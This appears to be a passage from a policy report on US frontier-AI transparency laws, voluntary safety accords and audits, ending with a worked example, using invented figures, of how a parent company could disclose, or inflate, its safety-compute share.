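California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, whose revenue together with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Affiliates include a developer's owner and any company under the same owner, so a lab with no sales counts as large if its parent is Alphabet or Meta. The duties still fall on whichever company trained the model.

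A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it deals with ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, outside testing, cybersecurity and internal governance. The list doesn't include compute, staff numbers or money. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally. The summaries sent to the office are exempt from the state's public records law.

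SB 53 could make a promise about safety resources enforceable. A large developer must comply with its own framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Google wrote into its framework that safety researchers would get a certain number of chip-hours, withholding them would break the law. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation to California's attorney general. OpenAI's safety researchers had no such protection in 2024. But the possibility of a penalty gives companies a reason to keep numbers out of their frameworks.

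New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's law but also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement identifying themselves and their owners. A developer with a listed parent has to name only owners of 50% or more, while one whose ultimate parent is private must name everyone who holds at least 5%. ByteDance would therefore have to reveal more about its investors than Alphabet would, if the law applied to one of ByteDance's models.

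The statement must contain "all the information required by the office". The office is a new one in the state's Department of Financial Services that will administer the law. This wording may let officials ask for staffing or compute figures without a new law, although the statute lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the legislature amended the law to define large developers by revenue instead of compute. Officials therefore have one less reason to ask for compute figures, since they can find Alphabet's revenue in its annual report, but they will still need to know whether a model passed 10²⁶ operations.

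### Audits in Illinois

Illinois adopted its law in July 2026. The audits it requires begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes it as the only American AI law that requires third-party audits. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required such audits every year, according to a summary by the bill-tracking service LegiPlex.

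The Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer can restrict copying and note-taking, and can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises.

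The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied and describes any material deviations. The auditor also assesses internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment" of senior staff responsible for those controls. An auditor might want to see a safety team's budget to judge whether its leader has real power, but the law doesn't require the auditor to report the amount. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Unredacted reports and the auditor's working papers are exempt from the state's freedom of information law.

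An audit will be harder at an embedded lab. Another company in the group may own the data centres and hold the records of which team used which chips. The Illinois text gives the auditor access to necessary materials and doesn't limit this to the lab's own files, but it places the legal duty on the developer. An auditor of Google DeepMind might therefore have to persuade Google's infrastructure managers that it needs logs that also cover Search and paying customers.

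More audits may follow. Two members of Congress have published a draft bill that would have the federal government license private organisations to audit large developers, and Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system, according to DLA Piper.

### The federal reporting duty of 2023

The federal government once required more information about compute than any state does now. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report to the government when they trained models using more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California later chose (DLA Piper, 2025). It also required anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second (about 50,000 H100-equivalent chips at 8-bit speed) to report its location and total capacity.

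The duty to report clusters fell on whoever owned or acquired the machines, which for a lab inside a larger company usually means the parent. The reports would have given officials much better figures for the parent's large sites than satellite images can, but they wouldn't have shown how the parent divided the machines between its lab and its products, or how much of the lab's share went to safety.

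President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His June 2026 order relies on a voluntary framework. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes this framework as continuing the 2023 voluntary testing commitments, with more emphasis on cybersecurity and national security.

### Voluntary commitments

Most leading labs had published safety frameworks before any American law required them. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the European Code's measures, including its rule on resources for risk staff. None of the five companies appears to have promised its risk staff a fixed share of money or compute in its framework. If one did, state law could now make the promise binding.

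On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Meta, xAI, Anthropic and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon, both large parent companies of AI labs, therefore made no commitment under the accord.

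Companies that signed the "Super Intelligence" safety accord agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the team and the outside reviewer, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord creates no legal duty. It also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so an outsider might be unable to compare the findings on Google with those on Meta.

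The board committee could matter more at a lab inside a large company than at a stand-alone one. Google DeepMind has no independent board, so the committee would presumably consist of Alphabet directors, who have the authority to ask why Search received chips that a safety team had requested. But the committee receives the reports in private, and the accord, as publicly described, doesn't require it to look at budgets.

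Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An evaluator who spends months inside a lab would be more likely than a yearly auditor to notice that a safety team couldn't get computing power. Both are stand-alone labs, and no parent company of an embedded lab appears to have made a similar promise.

### Who can see what

| Information | Who outside the company can see it | Where the duty comes from |
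|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and summaries of risk assessments | Public, with redactions | California; New York from 2027; Illinois from 2028; the EU Code, in summary |
| Compute and energy used to train a model | Regulator only, on request | EU AI Act |
| Records of key decisions on managing risk, which could include resources | Regulator only, on request | EU Code, for companies that signed the safety chapter |
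| Risks from a lab's internal use of its own models | Regulator only, in summary | California; New York from 2027; Illinois from 2028 |
| Detailed evidence that a lab followed its framework | Auditor only; the public gets a redacted report | Illinois from 2028 |
| A lab's total compute, and the amount it spends on safety | Nobody, as a matter of routine | None |

### Three ways to disclose more

A legislature could require every large lab to publish a single figure for safety spending, using a fixed definition. Outsiders could then compare labs and see whether a lab's spending rose or fell. But any fixed definition will leave out something useful, and labs would have a reason to move money from work that doesn't count to work that does. The definition would also need regular updates, after which new figures would no longer be comparable with those from earlier years.

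Confidential filing would protect more of the companies' secrets than public disclosure would. Each lab would give a regulator detailed figures, and the regulator would publish only industry totals. Similarly, from 2028 New York's office must publish a yearly report of anonymised, combined information about safety incidents. Confidential filing would also let the regulator examine how a parent company divides its shared chips, which no short public statement could fully explain.

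An industry total can, however, hide a lab that does no safety work. If five labs together used 500 million chip-hours for safety, one might have used 400 million and another none. The regulator would also need enough skilled staff to notice a misleading filing. The experts who drafted the European safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

The third possibility is an auditor's statement that a lab delivered the resources it had promised. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. A lab could extend this to resources by promising them in its framework, and the Illinois auditor would then have to check whether it kept the promise. The public would learn the result even if the amount stayed secret.

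Such a statement would have helped in the dispute over OpenAI's promise to give 20% of its compute to safety work. An auditor with access to contracts and usage logs could have established how much compute went to that work. But the auditor couldn't have determined whether OpenAI was on schedule, because the company never said how it would spread the compute over the four years the promise covered. A lab could also pass every audit by promising very little, and no current law requires it to promise anything.

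For a lab inside a larger company, the auditor's statement looks the most practical of the three, because any figure is of little use until someone has examined the parent company's records. The statement would be far more useful if the lab also published the amount.

### What a usable disclosure could look like

In an example with invented figures, a parent company runs an average of 1 million H100-equivalent chips (H100e) throughout a year. This gives 1 million × 8,760 hours, or 8.76 billion H100e-hours.

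| Use of the parent's chips | Million H100e-hours |
|---|---|
| Safety research and testing | 150 |
| Other research and development on frontier models | 2,850 |
| Serving the lab's models to users | 2,000 |
| Everything else, such as advertising and cloud customers | 3,760 |
| Total | 8,760 |

The numerator is the 150 million hours used for alignment research, tests for dangerous capabilities, and research on monitoring and controlling AI systems. It excludes ordinary security, content moderation and training models to follow instructions. A job that advances safety and capability equally counts as capability work, as in Anthropic's measurements.

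The denominator is all research and development on frontier models anywhere in the group, including the safety work:

> safety share = 150 ÷ (150 + 2,850) = 5%

The company divides shared chips by time, using logs from the software that assigns jobs to machines. If a chip trains a model for 12 hours and processes search queries for the next 12, only the first 12 hours count in the denominator. Rented chips count the same way as chips the parent owns. If a team reserves a chip and leaves it idle, those hours count in the denominator but not the numerator, so a lab can't raise its safety share by reserving chips it doesn't use.

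At the start of the year, the lab promised its safety teams 180 million hours of compute. It publishes the table, the 5% and the number of full-time safety staff. The auditor adds that the teams received 83% of the promised compute. Without that statement, a reader might think 5% was a good result and not know that the lab gave the teams less than it promised.

A company worried about its rivals could publish the table a year late and the auditor's statement on time. But the law might give it little reason to keep the promise. The missing 30 million hours would be worth about $30 million at $1 an hour, while New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million.

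The company could also raise the 5% figure without doing any more safety work. A test of a model's programming ability can resemble a test of whether it could hack into a network. If the lab relabelled 90 million hours of ordinary programming tests as tests for dangerous capabilities, its reported safety hours would rise to 240 million and the safety share to 8%.

A parent company could also move 1,000 million hours of model development to the Search team and describe them as product work, an option a stand-alone lab mostly lacks. The denominator would fall to 2,000 million hours, raising the reported share from the original 5% to 7.5%. If the company used both tricks, it could report 12%. An auditor could look for them by choosing jobs at random, reading their code and asking the engineers what the work was for. The auditor would need Search's logs as well as the lab's, because the relabelled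 development would no longer appear in the lab's records.

Even an accurate count of computing hours would not show whether safety researchers could make good use of them. The parent company could exploit this by giving them older chips with too little memory for its largest models, or by offering most of the hours in December, when nobody had time to plan useful experiments. An auditor would have to ask the researchers whether they got machines they could use when they needed them.
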